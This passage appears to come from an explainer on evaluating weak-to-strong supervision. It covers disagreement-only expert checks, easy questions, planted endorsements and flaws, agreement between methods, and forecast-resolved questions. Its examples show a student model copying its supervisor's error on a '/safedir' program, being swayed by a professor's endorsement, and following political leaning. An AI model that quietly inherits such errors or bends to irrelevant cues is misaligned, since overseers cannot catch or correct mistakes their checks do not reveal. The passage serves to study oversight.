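Experts could save effort by checking only cases where student and supervisor disagree. On yes-or-no questions, if the two disagree on a fraction *d* of cases and the student is right in a fraction *s* of those, then

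student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy = *d*(2*s* − 1).

Suppose the student and the reviewer disagree on 20% of questions, and experts find the student right in 70 of 100 disagreements. The student is then about 8 points more accurate than the reviewer, give or take 4. If the experts checked 100 random questions instead, the margin would be about 9 points either way. But checking only disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the student has copied from the reviewer. If the student accepts the "/safedir" program as the reviewer did, the experts will never see it. The experts also need fresh questions for the final check if they have used the earlier ones to choose settings.

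**Easy questions with known answers** can expose a broken method, but they can't expose a student that imitates its supervisor. It is also hard to tell which questions are easy. When Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty, it tended to rate longer ones as harder, though the extra context may have made them easier for small models.

**Planted distractors.** A developer could attach a professor's endorsement to a random half of the programs. Sound programs would be about equally common in both halves, so if the student accepted many more of the endorsed ones, the endorsement must have influenced it. This test needs no correct labels, but it covers only distractors that the developer has thought of. The developer can also insert known flaws into programs, which provides correct labels for those flaws, but only for kinds of flaw that people already know about.

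Agreement between different methods seems like stronger evidence, but it depends on the methods making independent mistakes. If three methods do so, are equally accurate, and do better than chance, we can calculate their accuracy from how often they agree. For example, if each pair agrees on 68% of yes-or-no questions, each method must be right 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In the stress tests, very different methods followed political leaning, so their agreement there would have reflected a shared mistake.

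Finally, a developer could ask questions whose answers will become known later, such as whether anyone will report a security flaw in a program within a year. The supervisor can't supply the answers in advance, and experts don't have to work them out. But the results may come too late to prevent harm, and a student could predict reports well by learning which programs attract the most scrutiny. An unreported flaw would also count as no flaw, so a student that warned of the FFmpeg flaw when it first appeared would have seemed wrong for sixteen years.
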